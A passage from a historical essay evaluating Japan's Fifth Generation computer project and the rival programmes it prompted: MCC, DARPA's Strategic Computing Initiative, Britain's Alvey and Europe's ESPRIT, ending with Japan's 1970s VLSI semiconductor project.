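| System | Processors | MLIPS | MLIPS per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
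| PIM/m | 256 | 153 | 0.6 |
| PIM/p | 512 | 156 | 0.3 |
| Sun SS-10/30 workstation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DEC AXP | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

One DEC processor therefore ran KL1 about six times as fast as a PIM/m processor and twelve times as fast as a PIM/p processor. In theory, about 42 DEC processors would have matched either of the large PIMs.

These are peak figures from different compilers, and LIPS results depend heavily on the test program. KLIC was a new compiler, so some of the difference may come from better software. The DEC processor was also newer than the PIM designs. Most importantly, the single-processor version of KLIC lost no time exchanging data between processors, as forty-two DEC processors working together would have. But the gap per processor is large, even though the commercial processor was not designed for logic programming.

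Some reviewers foresaw the problem in 1992. Warren wrote that the latest commercial processors already matched the PSI machines, and he thought commercial parallel computers might come close to the PIMs once ICOT's software ran on them. Stevens, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, asked whether special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based systems a performance advantage and answered "NO". Bibel disagreed. He expected specialised machines to prove crucial for logic programming in the long run, though he conceded that general-purpose machines might improve fast enough to cancel out the advantage before a specialised one was ready. The KLIC results support Stevens and Warren, at least for the early 1990s.

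The large parallel machine became outdated more slowly than its custom processors. In late 1994 Uchida still found that the commercial parallel computers available to researchers had too few processors and too little memory for many of ICOT's applications. The project correctly expected computers to use more processors at once, but it spent heavily on designing its own, which were soon overtaken by processors made for the much larger commercial market.

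Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, saw a modest benefit for the companies. Japanese makers had little experience of designing microprocessors when the project started, and the PIMs gave them some. He admitted that they could presumably have gained that experience from a more conventional machine.

### The reviewers and their interests

Almost everyone who evaluated the project in detail had some stake in it. MITI organised the official committee and had paid for the work under review. The foreign reviewers who attended the evaluation workshop in June 1992 came mostly from logic programming, and many had worked with ICOT. Tick had spent a year there on an American grant. Stevens had run joint research between ICOT and Argonne National Laboratory. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision of logic-based computing since 1979 and admitted that readers might think his judgement biased.

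Shapiro (1992) described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the ministry to keep ICOT going. He added that, as far as he knew, they had not coordinated, and that perhaps their views were sensible. He then made his own request, for grants of ¥10 million a year to research groups that would use ICOT's software.

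These reviewers wanted ICOT to survive, which makes their praise weak evidence and their criticisms more persuasive. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long term than the software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake.

### Scientific value

Reviews of the project's science were favourable. *Report on FGCS Project*, from ECRC, a European institute with a similar research programme, said that its scientific success was "not to be disputed". Bibel judged the project an outstanding success. In his view, the rest of the computing world had dismissed logic as too slow and unsuitable for programs such as operating systems, which must keep track of constantly changing conditions. He thought ICOT had disproved this by writing PIMOS, which had grown to about 133,000 lines, entirely in KL1.

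Warren called the project "a considerable success" and thought its research was on a par with that of ECRC, the American consortium MCC and the Swedish institute SICS. This standard was more useful than Bibel's because it compared ICOT with real alternatives. It was also less flattering, because matching institutes founded in response to the project is a much smaller achievement than opening a new generation of computers, which the official committee thought the project had done.

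Shapiro had hoped that ICOT would prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior. He concluded that it had shown the approach to be practical but not conclusively better. One reason was that little time was left for applications after the machines were ready. He thought it mattered more that ICOT's own researchers had chosen and written the applications, and argued that people who needed them should do this instead.

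Stevens summarized the results as answers to a list of questions. He concluded that a complete and useful computing system could be built on logic programming, but that it was not so much easier to use that people would immediately switch. He thought logic programming would probably not become a major alternative to object-oriented programming, which was gaining ground elsewhere. He did not regard the negative answers as failures, since basic research exists to find such things out, and he noted that only Japan had been willing to pay for the answers.

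His expectations about adoption proved correct. Shapiro wrote in 2026 that concurrent logic programming went out of fashion when the project ended. Some of its ideas survived in Erlang, a language for programs made of many small processes that exchange messages, which Shapiro considers perhaps the field's closest descendant. At least one commercial product, Ubique's chat program Virtual Places, was written in a concurrent logic language, but after AOL bought the company in 1995, programmers moved the code to C.

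Shapiro blames the low adoption on how hard the techniques were for average programmers, which fits Warren's complaint that KL1 was too demanding for its users. He now has the AI model Claude write programs in his new language while people supervise the design, and he argues that this removes that obstacle. If he is right, the technique that ICOT developed for running AI may become practical, but so far the evidence comes from his own projects.

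### Commercial value

Hardly anyone claimed that the project was a commercial success. Bibel wrote that an economist would have to call it "a total failure", because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He thought this was the wrong test for basic research, whose effects might take many years to appear. Tick reported that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure.

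The press judged the project by its commercial results. On 5 June 1992, two days after the evaluation workshop, The New York Times published an article headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Watkins, of San José State University, reproduces part of the article. Japanese executives quoted in the article still thought that joint projects between government and industry could be valuable even if they yielded no useful products.

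Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, rejected the commercial test. They argued that the project was meant to produce basic research for the international community, not to improve Japan's industrial competitiveness. They concluded that it had met its main objective, based on its academic influence, its benefits to other countries and its success in funding research that companies would not have funded alone.

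The record does not fully support their claim about the goal. The planners promised original research, but they also wanted leadership, bargaining power and help with Japan's social problems. Hewitt thought MITI wanted Japan's computer industry to leapfrog America's. Most plausibly, MITI had several goals, and the emphasis on basic research grew as products became less likely. If MITI had never expected any commercial benefit, it would have had little reason to bring in all the main computer makers.

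Stevens thought the confusion had been there from the beginning. Reviewers applied the standards of basic research and of product development to the same project, and he doubted that outsiders had ever understood which one Japan intended. He concluded that government-supported industrial consortia may not be able to "read the market" over long periods, so joint projects of this kind should probably be short. This problem applies to the PIM processors, whose designers had to commit themselves years before they could know how fast commercial processors would become.

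Treleaven made the strongest case for an indirect commercial benefit. He believed that the project's launch led Japanese companies to move major resources into software, and that during the 1980s Japan's software industry overtook Europe's and came much closer to America's. He offered no figures, and the companies might have invested in software anyway as computers spread.

### Training and prestige

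Tick thought that most foreign reviews had overlooked the project's subtler successes in training a generation of computer scientists. Young engineers at ICOT worked with people from rival companies, used email, joined working groups with professors and presented their research abroad, all of which was unusual for corporate researchers in Japan in the early 1980s. ICOT also seemed to produce an exceptionally high share of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation. Several members changed employers, which surprised some of the companies.

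Tick called these opinions unsubstantiated, but other sources support them. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved to major universities, which is firm evidence of mobility, and Odagiri and colleagues regarded the spread of knowledge as the project's most important benefit. The New York Times article, despite its headline, reported that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

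It is less clear whether Japan needed a large computer project to get this benefit. Tick was unsure whether the new contacts would last without another project. He recommended a permanent institute of computer science that could train people without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

The project also improved Japan's scientific reputation. Stevens asked whether it had given the country new visibility in computer science and answered "ABSOLUTELY YES". The official committee quoted Gilles Kahn of the French research institute INRIA, who said that Europeans had previously seen Japan's technology but not the faces of its researchers. Bibel observed that Western scientists had seldom taken their Japanese colleagues seriously before the project but now treated them as equals.

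The same publicity hurt the project's reputation with the public. Warren thought the original announcement had raised expectations that no project could have met, which made it hard for the media to judge the outcome a success. Bibel added that the public had mistaken a long-term vision in the first report for the project's targets. Both explanations are convenient for the project's supporters, but MITI bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding because it published that vision while it was seeking a budget.

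### Whether the project failed

The dispute over whether the project failed is mostly about what standard to judge it by. Bibel and the newspapers agreed that it had produced no important product, but disagreed about whether a ten-year programme of basic research should have produced one, which further measurement of the PIMs could not settle.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether ICOT's plan had been too rigid. Warren thought that nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables had made it hard to change direction. Bibel considered it a major virtue that Japan had kept its long-range goals unchanged for so long. The project's history supports parts of both accounts. ICOT changed its language and several of its goals, so its research was more flexible than Warren suggested. But it never seriously reconsidered building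 its own parallel hardware, the part of the plan that commercial progress undermined most.

Treleaven defended the decision to base everything on logic, arguing that there was no real alternative at the time because neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, were still at least seven years away. He considered the plan itself the most valuable part of the project and thought it was still relevant in 1992. As evidence, he said the plan for MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, was almost identical to the old one with "logic" replaced by "neural networks".

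## How the United States, Britain and the European Community responded

### The warning about Japan

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, was an invited speaker at the Tokyo conference in October 1981. He praised the Japanese plan and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn that the plan was a threat, as Garvey recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018).

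Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck turned the warning into a book, *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They argued that computers were creating a new kind of national wealth, based more on knowledge than on raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so in their view it had to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry". They concluded that a national AI project could only be a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, and warned that the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They proposed a large, concentrated American project, which they compared to the space shuttle programme and considered essential to national defence.

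The weakest step in the argument is the inference from Japan's motives to its prospects. A country may badly need to lead an industry and still lack the means, and the Japanese project's budget was small. The argument also depended on AI soon becoming good enough to decide which economy came first.

Joseph Weizenbaum, creator of the early conversation program ELIZA, attacked that assumption in *The New York Review of Books* on 27 October 1983. He agreed that the Japanese ambitions were very large, but noted that 25 years earlier American researchers had said machines would soon have nearly the same abilities. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1958 that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. They had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

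Failed predictions do not prove the next one wrong, but they gave Americans good reason to doubt that Japan would achieve in ten years what they themselves had failed to achieve in twenty-five, and so to doubt the threat. The review had no visible effect on funding. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) completed its plan for a large AI programme the next day, and six weeks later the president signed the law that funded its first year.

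### The companies' consortium

American companies had started to organise before the book appeared. The Japanese plan alarmed Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought 18 industry leaders together in Orlando early in 1982, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the American response. DARPA commissioned this history and then withdrew its support, and the two historians never got full access to the agency's records.

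The Orlando meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that formed in January 1983 and opened that September. Garvey counts 13 founding companies, while Roland and Shiman count 19 at the opening and 21 by 1985, when the research budget was approaching $70 million. Companies paid to join, at first $150,000 and later $1 million, and then chose which of four research programmes to support: computer-aided design, computer architecture, software or chip packaging. Those that paid for a programme received exclusive licences to its patents for three years.

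MCC was organized like a Japanese consortium, but its member companies set the goals and supplied the money. The government helped mainly by reducing the legal risk. Competitors who did research together could be sued under antitrust law, and in 1984 Congress cut the damages for registered ventures to a third of the normal level. IBM and AT&T stayed out, possibly because the Justice Department had only recently stopped investigating them. Members came and went, and over eight years they invested about $300 million. In 2000 the board voted to dissolve the consortium.

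MCC is good evidence of an announcement effect, because companies committed their own money within two years of the Tokyo conference. It is less clear that they were reacting to the Fifth Generation project in particular, because Japanese chip makers were already taking sales from American ones and much of MCC's research was on chip design and packaging. Forty American companies also founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982, which paid for chip research at universities.

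### How DARPA sold its programme

The much larger public response, the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), began with Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the protocols that connect the internet. He became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and it reached $82 million by 1982. For reasons that didn't depend on Japan, Kahn believed that computers would determine which countries led the world, and that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress.

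Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981 and asked his staff for new ideas. Kahn's proposal reached him that autumn, just as the Japanese were presenting theirs. Cooper thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate languages. He came to believe their project was no major threat to the United States, but he saw that it could help him get new funding.

In September 1982 Kahn drafted a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. He justified it as a response to competition from Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and now seemed to be aiming for AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his next draft, in May 1983, he named the Soviet Union as the rival instead. The core research on chips, parallel computers and AI stayed much the same, which suggests that DARPA wanted the research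 first and chose the rival to suit its audience.

Congress was the audience most worried about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Feigenbaum testified before another House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable".

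Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. His admission is strong evidence about DARPA's motives, since he had little to gain by making it. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

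### Three military applications

The SCI was meant to advance a whole field at once. Kahn drew it as a pyramid, with shared research facilities at the bottom and chips, computer architecture and AI stacked above them in that order. Each layer was supposed to make the next one possible. He expected the research to lead to useful products but did not want to name them in advance. To him, that was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

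Cooper thought nobody in Washington would fund the programme unless it promised products. The final plan of 28 October 1983 therefore included three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the programme's history, lists them as robotic vehicles for the army, a "pilot's associate" for the air force and battle management software for the navy. The planners expected the needs of these systems to drive the research.

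Each application had numerical targets. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at most 100 a second. For vision, the vehicle would need a computer at least 250 times faster than ordinary computers of the time.

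The vehicle was the least successful of the three. Martin Marietta built it, and it passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, but DARPA cancelled it before it could do what the plan described. Computers had become fast enough to process the images, but researchers found no reliable method for turning millions of data points into a coherent picture of the ground ahead. Carnegie Mellon University continued the work with its own NavLab vehicles. By 2002 these were far more capable than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, but still fell short of the original target.

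The Pilot's Associate was to be a set of five cooperating expert systems that would plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and talk with the pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes its development. In 1986 DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to cover half the cost of the work because they hoped it would help them win the contract for the air force's next fighter.

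Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when conditions changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it needed 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. The managers expected this and were counting on faster computers to speed it up. After a second successful demonstration in November 1989, the air force began preparing the system for real aircraft. The project ended around 1991 without producing a usable associate, although some of its components and methods were useful for later systems.

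Battle management went much better. The navy installed an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii that monitored the readiness of ships and helped to assign them. By 1987 the system took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff 15 hours. Officers could question it in ordinary naval English, and it recognised about 5,000 words. Another system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986 and impressed the navy, though it could not keep up with events.

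One reason for this success was that the navy ran the test site itself, so the developers learned early what its officers needed. Secrecy still hindered development, because Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearance and had to develop the carrier's system with invented data. The navy filled in the real data and removed it whenever it sent the software back for improvement.

The nature of the task also mattered. Staff officers could explain how they assigned ships, and programmers could write their explanations as rules, but nobody could explain how people recognise a ditch. This supports Kahn's view that research would show which applications were possible, a conclusion Roland and Shiman share. Cooper's approach had been necessary to win the money, but it committed DARPA to a robot vehicle before anyone knew how to give one vision.

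### The rise and fall of the budget

The October 1983 plan called for about $600 million over the first five years. The table compares planned spending with the money the programme received.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The programme grew but received only about three-quarters of the planned total. The shortfall in 1985 arose mainly because DARPA transferred its research on radiation-resistant chips to the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan Reagan had announced in March 1983 to defend the country against nuclear missiles.

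The cuts of 1986 hurt the SCI more. To reduce the federal deficit, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. Reagan exempted missile defence and military pay, so other defence programmes lost more. Congress then reserved $12 million of the SCI's $116 million for a new computing centre at Syracuse University, which left $104 million for the planned work.

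The programme had also lost its advocates. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had written most of the final plan, left DARPA in 1985. James Tegnalia, the acting director who followed, was more interested in weapons than computers and held back some of the programme's money. His successor, Robert Duncan, favoured a plane that could fly to the edge of space.

These decisions had little to do with Japan. MITI was increasing its spending on the Fifth Generation project in the mid-1980s, so if rivalry with that project had been driving the American budget, the United States would probably not have let the SCI fall behind schedule then.

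### Why AI lost priority

DARPA's accounts show that it spent almost exactly $1 billion on the SCI by 1993, but the programme's purpose had changed by then. In June 1983 Cooper had told Congress that the armed forces had little use for existing supercomputers, which were built for numerical calculation. He wanted machines that could reason with symbols. Within a decade DARPA was spending the money on faster numerical calculation, under the name of high-performance computing.

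The change came from how managers responded to the budget cuts, not directly from the cuts themselves. In 1986 the AI projects lost less than a tenth of their money, while those on computer architecture lost more than a third. Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture projects, protected the prototypes of new parallel computers and cut almost everything else, including software and programming tools. The battle management and land vehicle teams did not get the parallel machines they had been expecting.

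Squires could soon show Congress and the Pentagon working hardware. The best-known example was the Connection Machine, which a new company called Thinking Machines built from thousands of simple processors. AI researchers had nothing comparable to show. They had hoped for a general-purpose expert system that anyone could fill with knowledge of a new subject, but they could not combine the necessary methods in a single program. Speech recognition did well, and by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words with over 90 percent accuracy, but this was a single skill, and the plan had called for broad machine intelligence.

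The new machines also suited numerical work better than AI. Kahn had explained why in his May 1983 draft. Programmers can usually divide a numerical calculation among processors in advance because they know its structure. In a symbolic program, the parts emerge only as it runs, so the computer has to keep dividing the work. ICOT overcame the same difficulty with its theorem prover only after years of building its language and machines around the problem.

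Squires then found a goal his machines could reach, a trillion operations a second. Other federal agencies wanted fast computers for scientific problems such as weather and chemistry, and a government-wide programme in high-performance computing formed around these "grand challenges". DARPA considered a second phase of the SCI aimed at machine intelligence but dropped it. In 1991 the agency put AI and software in one office and computer systems in another, which Squires ran.

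The SCI stalled by the definition used here, although most of its funding continued. The agency still had computer research to fund, but no successor program aimed at machine intelligence. Its managers had adapted sensibly to what the technology could do, as ICOT's had when they dropped speech and images. Managers in both countries kept building parallel computers but gave up the uses that had justified them.

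Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's 360 series, was one of two reviewers who had warned of trouble early on. In a 1984 report on the military uses of new computers, he doubted that AI was ready and objected to the emphasis on glamorous applications. He recommended small, powerful computers based on microprocessors, which the commercial market was already improving. Roland and Shiman consider this an important line of development that the SCI failed to anticipate.

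The programme also left out computer networks until the late 1980s, even though Kahn had made his name in that field. The National Science Foundation took the lead instead. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of the programme's history, contrasts the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the almost unfunded beginnings of the World Wide Web. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the web while working at CERN, a physics laboratory supported by European governments. But nobody had planned the web as a national programme, and DARPA's planners overlooked it.

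### Britain's Alvey Programme

Britain first considered joining the Japanese. Its computer maker ICL already had links with Fujitsu, and a government mission of officials, academics and company representatives attended the Tokyo conference to explore further cooperation. The Japanese did not need British hardware but were interested in British AI research. Donald Michie, a leading AI researcher, compared such a partnership to "collaborating with a vacuum cleaner".

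The British government decided to copy the Japanese approach. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a national programme in four fields: advanced chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers. Ray, who later helped evaluate the Alvey Programme, calls it a direct response to the Japanese announcement. Two ministries and the research council for science and engineering supplied £200 million, and companies added £150 million.

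Sources give different dates for the programme. Ray says it began in 1983 and lasted five years, while others say it ran from 1984 to 1990. The dates probably differ because the research began later than the government's decision. A project could not receive public money until all its partners had signed an agreement on who would own the results, and many of these agreements took a long time to negotiate. Projects typically lasted three years, so those that began late would have continued well after the five years of funding were supposed to end.

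The Alvey programme supported about 200 projects and met its designers' goals for research. University and company researchers who had rarely worked together formed lasting networks, and more people came to work in the field. But the programme did not produce the industrial results ministers wanted. The evaluators reported that British firms lost market share while it ran and that foreign owners took over some of the largest, wholly or in part.

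Several weaknesses came from organising the research through consortia. A company that wanted to change direction when the market changed needed the consent of its partners and the government, and if it withdrew, it disrupted everyone else's work. There were also problems outside the programme. Many firms had weak connections between their research and their factories, and the evaluators thought Britain also needed investors who would wait longer for returns. Japanese firms had fewer of these problems, so the same kind of consortium could help them more.

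Alvey was supposed to be the first half of a ten-year plan, but the government funded only those five years and then a much smaller follow-on programme.

### The European ESPRIT programme

The European Community responded with the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT), which supported joint projects by companies and research institutes from different member countries. Garvey puts its budget at $1.5 billion over five years. That figure covers only the first phase, which began in 1984, and includes participants' required matching contributions. Later phases ran until 1998, so totals for the whole of ESPRIT are much higher.

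Garvey thinks the size of the SCI inspired the Europeans to spend even more, but the dates make this doubtful. He takes the $1.5 billion from a magazine article of November 1983, a month before Reagan signed the SCI's first appropriation. The Europeans could have heard about DARPA's proposal earlier that year, but a programme involving several governments and many companies takes a long time to prepare. ESPRIT and the SCI look more like parallel reactions to Japan and to American and Japanese sales than like steps in an arms race.

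Unlike the other public programmes, ESPRIT gave companies from different countries a reason to work together, which the Community wanted whatever Japan did. This probably helps explain why ESPRIT lasted longer than Alvey. It did not make Europe a leader in computing. Ray found that Western collaborative programmes had often strengthened research without making firms as competitive as their governments had hoped.

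| Programme | Start | Initial budget | Who paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Member companies | Companies dissolved it after 2000 vote |
| SCI | 1983 | About $600 million planned for five years | US government, with some company money | High-performance computing |
| Alvey | 1983 | £350 million | 57% government, 43% companies | A smaller programme |
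| ESPRIT | 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years | Half Community, half participants | Further phases until 1998 |

### Whether Japan caused the race

The announcement had its clearest effect in Britain. The government sent people to Tokyo, considered joining the project, and then designed a programme on what it took to be the Japanese model. British ministers were already worried about their computer industry and increasingly willing to intervene, so they might have acted anyway. But it is hard to see why they would have chosen collaborative research on these subjects in 1983 without the Japanese example.

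The Japanese project had a smaller effect in the United States. The Defense Department had begun a $320.5 million programme to improve military chips in 1979, and Kahn had been rebuilding DARPA's computing budget since the same year. The Reagan administration wanted to double defence spending in five years and was looking for advanced technology that the Soviet Union could not match, so an ambitious proposal from DARPA had a good chance of approval. The proposal's three applications were all weapons or aids to commanders, and none was needed to compete with Fujitsu.

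Japan's project helped DARPA get more money for the SCI, and get it sooner. The SCI's first-year budget of $49 million equaled about 60 percent of the 1982 budget of Kahn's office, and it came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. Cooper believed he needed a strong argument to get that much, and he found that citing Japan persuaded Congress. Without the Tokyo conference, DARPA would probably still have expanded its research on parallel computers and AI, but more slowly and with less public attention.

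Much of the alarm was about chips rather than AI. When Battista warned Cooper about Japan, he talked about Japanese companies "invading our microelectronics industry" and about what had happened to American car makers. Kahn's first draft made the same comparison with memory chips. Both men were reasoning from products Japan already sold. The same AI plan from a country without those products would have frightened far fewer people, so the announcement's effect depended on Japan's earlier commercial success as much as on the plan itself.

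### Garvey's case against the researchers

Garvey attributes the race mainly to AI researchers' need for money. In the 1960s they had won generous military funding by promising intelligent machines. When the machines did not appear, each new proposal had to promise more than the last, until DARPA lost patience in the early 1970s and cut many of their budgets. Promises no longer won funding after that, but in Garvey's account, Feigenbaum saw that the Pentagon might still pay for AI research if it feared that Japan would get there first.

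Good evidence supports part of this. Feigenbaum had long received money from DARPA and worked in the field that the new programmes would fund. Asked in a 2007 interview whether his book had helped start the SCI, he said it had "a huge influence" and had won over congressional staff. Cooper's account of how he invoked Japan backs up Feigenbaum's claim.

But the book came too late to have started the programmes. Norris held his Orlando meeting in early 1982, and Kahn finished his first proposal that September. The book also did not mislead Kahn and Cooper, who designed the SCI, because they had judged the Japanese for themselves. Many of Feigenbaum's colleagues mocked him as "chicken little". Legislators seem to have found the threat more persuasive than specialists did, and officials who wanted the money seem to have done at least as much as any researcher to spread the alarm.

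In a later article for the *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey adds that American experts misrepresented the project as an attack on their economy, when it was an open, international effort aimed at public goods, with no commercial products planned. His account fits how ICOT behaved, but it is less fair to foreigners given what they could know in 1981, when the planning committee was writing about leadership and bargaining power and all the big Japanese computer makers were involved.

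Garvey also argues that Western countries applied a double standard. American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure, he writes, but nobody held MCC, the SCI, Alvey or ESPRIT similarly accountable. He cites as typical a conference participant's remark that the SCI was already a success because "we've got the money".

That remark dates from 1985, when the SCI was barely two years old, so it is little evidence of how people judged the results. Two of the programmes did receive critical reviews. Alvey's evaluators said openly that its effect on competitiveness was disappointing, and Roland and Shiman concluded that the SCI never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. They also note that federal auditors noticed in 1993 that the SCI's purpose had changed from AI to high-performance computing.

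Garvey is more convincing about reputation. MITI asked foreign experts to evaluate its project, while DARPA let the SCI fade away under a new name without a similar review, and Congress did not demand one. Roland and Shiman criticize this, arguing that an agency that expects most of its ambitious projects to fail has reason to promise too much at the start and say little at the end. The Japanese project therefore looked worse partly because MITI made it easier to inspect.

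### How long the pressure lasted

Budgets only weakly support the idea that Japan's project put sustained pressure on other governments. Funding for the American Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) dipped in 1987 and peaked in 1988 but stayed below the plan throughout, and domestic politics explain most of the changes. Britain cut its spending after the first five years, and only the European Community's ESPRIT program went on to large new phases.

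Companies spent substantial sums, but for different reasons. MCC's members invested voluntarily, which is the best evidence that some firms felt real pressure. Alvey and ESPRIT required companies to contribute as a condition of support. Lockheed and McDonnell paid half the cost of the Pilot's Associate because the two American companies were competing with each other for a fighter contract.

The governments responded little to one another's progress after all four programmes had begun by 1984. A race in the full sense would have required Japan to speed up because of the SCI and DARPA to speed up because of ICOT's machines. MITI kept to its three stages and extended the last by a year, partly to pursue its original goal of a thousand processors, as Ray reports. DARPA shifted towards numerical computing in the late 1980s, just as ICOT was preparing to build its largest inference machines.

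The successor programs mostly had other goals. The American high-performance computing program dropped the aim of machine intelligence, and Britain's follow-on program was small. ESPRIT continued to support information technology, but it also had the separate purpose of European integration.

Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, dates the race from the 1981 announcement and says that it ran for over a decade. This is right if it means the period when the programmes existed, but the effect of the announcement lasted about three years. It began in October 1981, peaked in 1982 and 1983, and had produced its last major programme by 1984. After that, the programmes continued because governments had committed money to them and researchers and companies depended on that money.

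The Japanese plan's influence faded partly because Congress and the European governments had approved programmes of their own. Officials no longer needed the plan as an argument and had to defend their budgets by results. The project also gave them no new cause for alarm, because Japanese researchers were publishing their work openly and specialists who read it could see that no commercial breakthrough was near. Meanwhile, the American deficit made every new programme harder to fund.

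Congress continued to worry about Japanese competition after it had stopped worrying about the unfinished Fifth Generation project. Japanese firms kept taking memory chip sales from American firms through the mid-1980s, which led the American government to share the cost of SEMATECH, a consortium of chip manufacturers, in 1987.

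## Other state-led computing programmes in Japan, the Soviet Union and China

From 1976 to 1980, MITI ran a joint semiconductor project with several of the companies whose memory chips alarmed Congress in the 1980s. The project is the standard example of successful Japanese planning. Comparing it with the Fifth Generation project suggests that planning works when a country is catching up but stalls at the frontier. Japan, the Soviet Union and China all tried both catch-up and frontier projects in these years, so their other programmes offer a rough test of that idea.

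### The semiconductor project

Very large-scale integration (VLSI) means putting tens of thousands of transistors or more on a single chip. In the mid-1970s an anonymous document circulated in Japan describing IBM's plans for a new range of computers, the Future System, which would depend on such chips. *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, an account by a former employee of Mitsubishi Electric, describes the stir it caused at MITI and the computer makers. In 1974 IBM spent ¥300 billion on research, more than the total sales of Fujitsu, Japan's leading computer maker.

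Sakakibara (1983) found in *From Imitation to Innovation* that the governing Liberal Democratic Party, rather than MITI or the companies, first proposed a shared laboratory in response. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba disliked the idea but accepted it to get the subsidy. The politicians left out Oki, which was in financial trouble. MITI also had a rival within the state, the public telephone company NTT, which had started its own VLSI project in 1975 with three of the same firms. Ray reports that MITI thought NTT had intruded on its territory.

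Sakakibara puts the project's cost at ¥70 billion over four years, and Ray puts it at ¥72 billion. Both say the government provided ¥30 billion, which Sakakibara describes as interest-free loans. That is a little over 40 percent of the total, well below the 60 percent given in the National Academies Press study. On Sakakibara's figures, the project spent an average of ¥17.5 billion a year, more than twice what the Fifth Generation project spent in its most expensive year.

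About 100 researchers worked in the shared laboratory, in a wing of NEC's research centre. The companies took half a year to agree on that location. The laboratory handled only basic technology that all five companies needed. Two other laboratories, one for each group of firms, did the applied work and received most of the money. Three of the six teams in the shared laboratory worked on drawing finer circuits. Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each led one of these three teams, so the project could compare several methods.

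By 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of electron-beam equipment that could draw lines one micrometre wide or less, and had applied for more than 1,000 patents. Only 16 percent of these patents came from inventors at different companies working together. The project also helped Japanese suppliers. Some 50 other firms, including Canon and Olympus, made experimental machines for the laboratory, and the foreign share of Japan's market for chip-making equipment fell from 70 or 80 percent to about 50 percent.

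Historians disagree about why the project worked. Sakakibara credits a clear target and deadline, good timing, and contact between researchers in the shared laboratory. Many ideas for making finer circuits already existed by 1976, and the project could test them systematically. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the project, thought his main task was to turn rivals into friends. He did this largely by drinking with them as often as he could.

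In *Divided Sun* (1995), Callon is less impressed by the cooperation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of the book, Callon considers the project at most a partial success. The companies set aside their differences because they were short of money, the subsidies were large and IBM threatened them all.

Callon's explanation fits the later record better. ICOT also brought researchers from rival companies together in one building, but no commercial success followed, so a shared laboratory cannot have been enough. The VLSI money, by contrast, was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research in a year. It was not large by American standards, and the head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford as much alone. The political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Ray quotes, thought the Japanese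 companies would probably have made the same advances later anyway.

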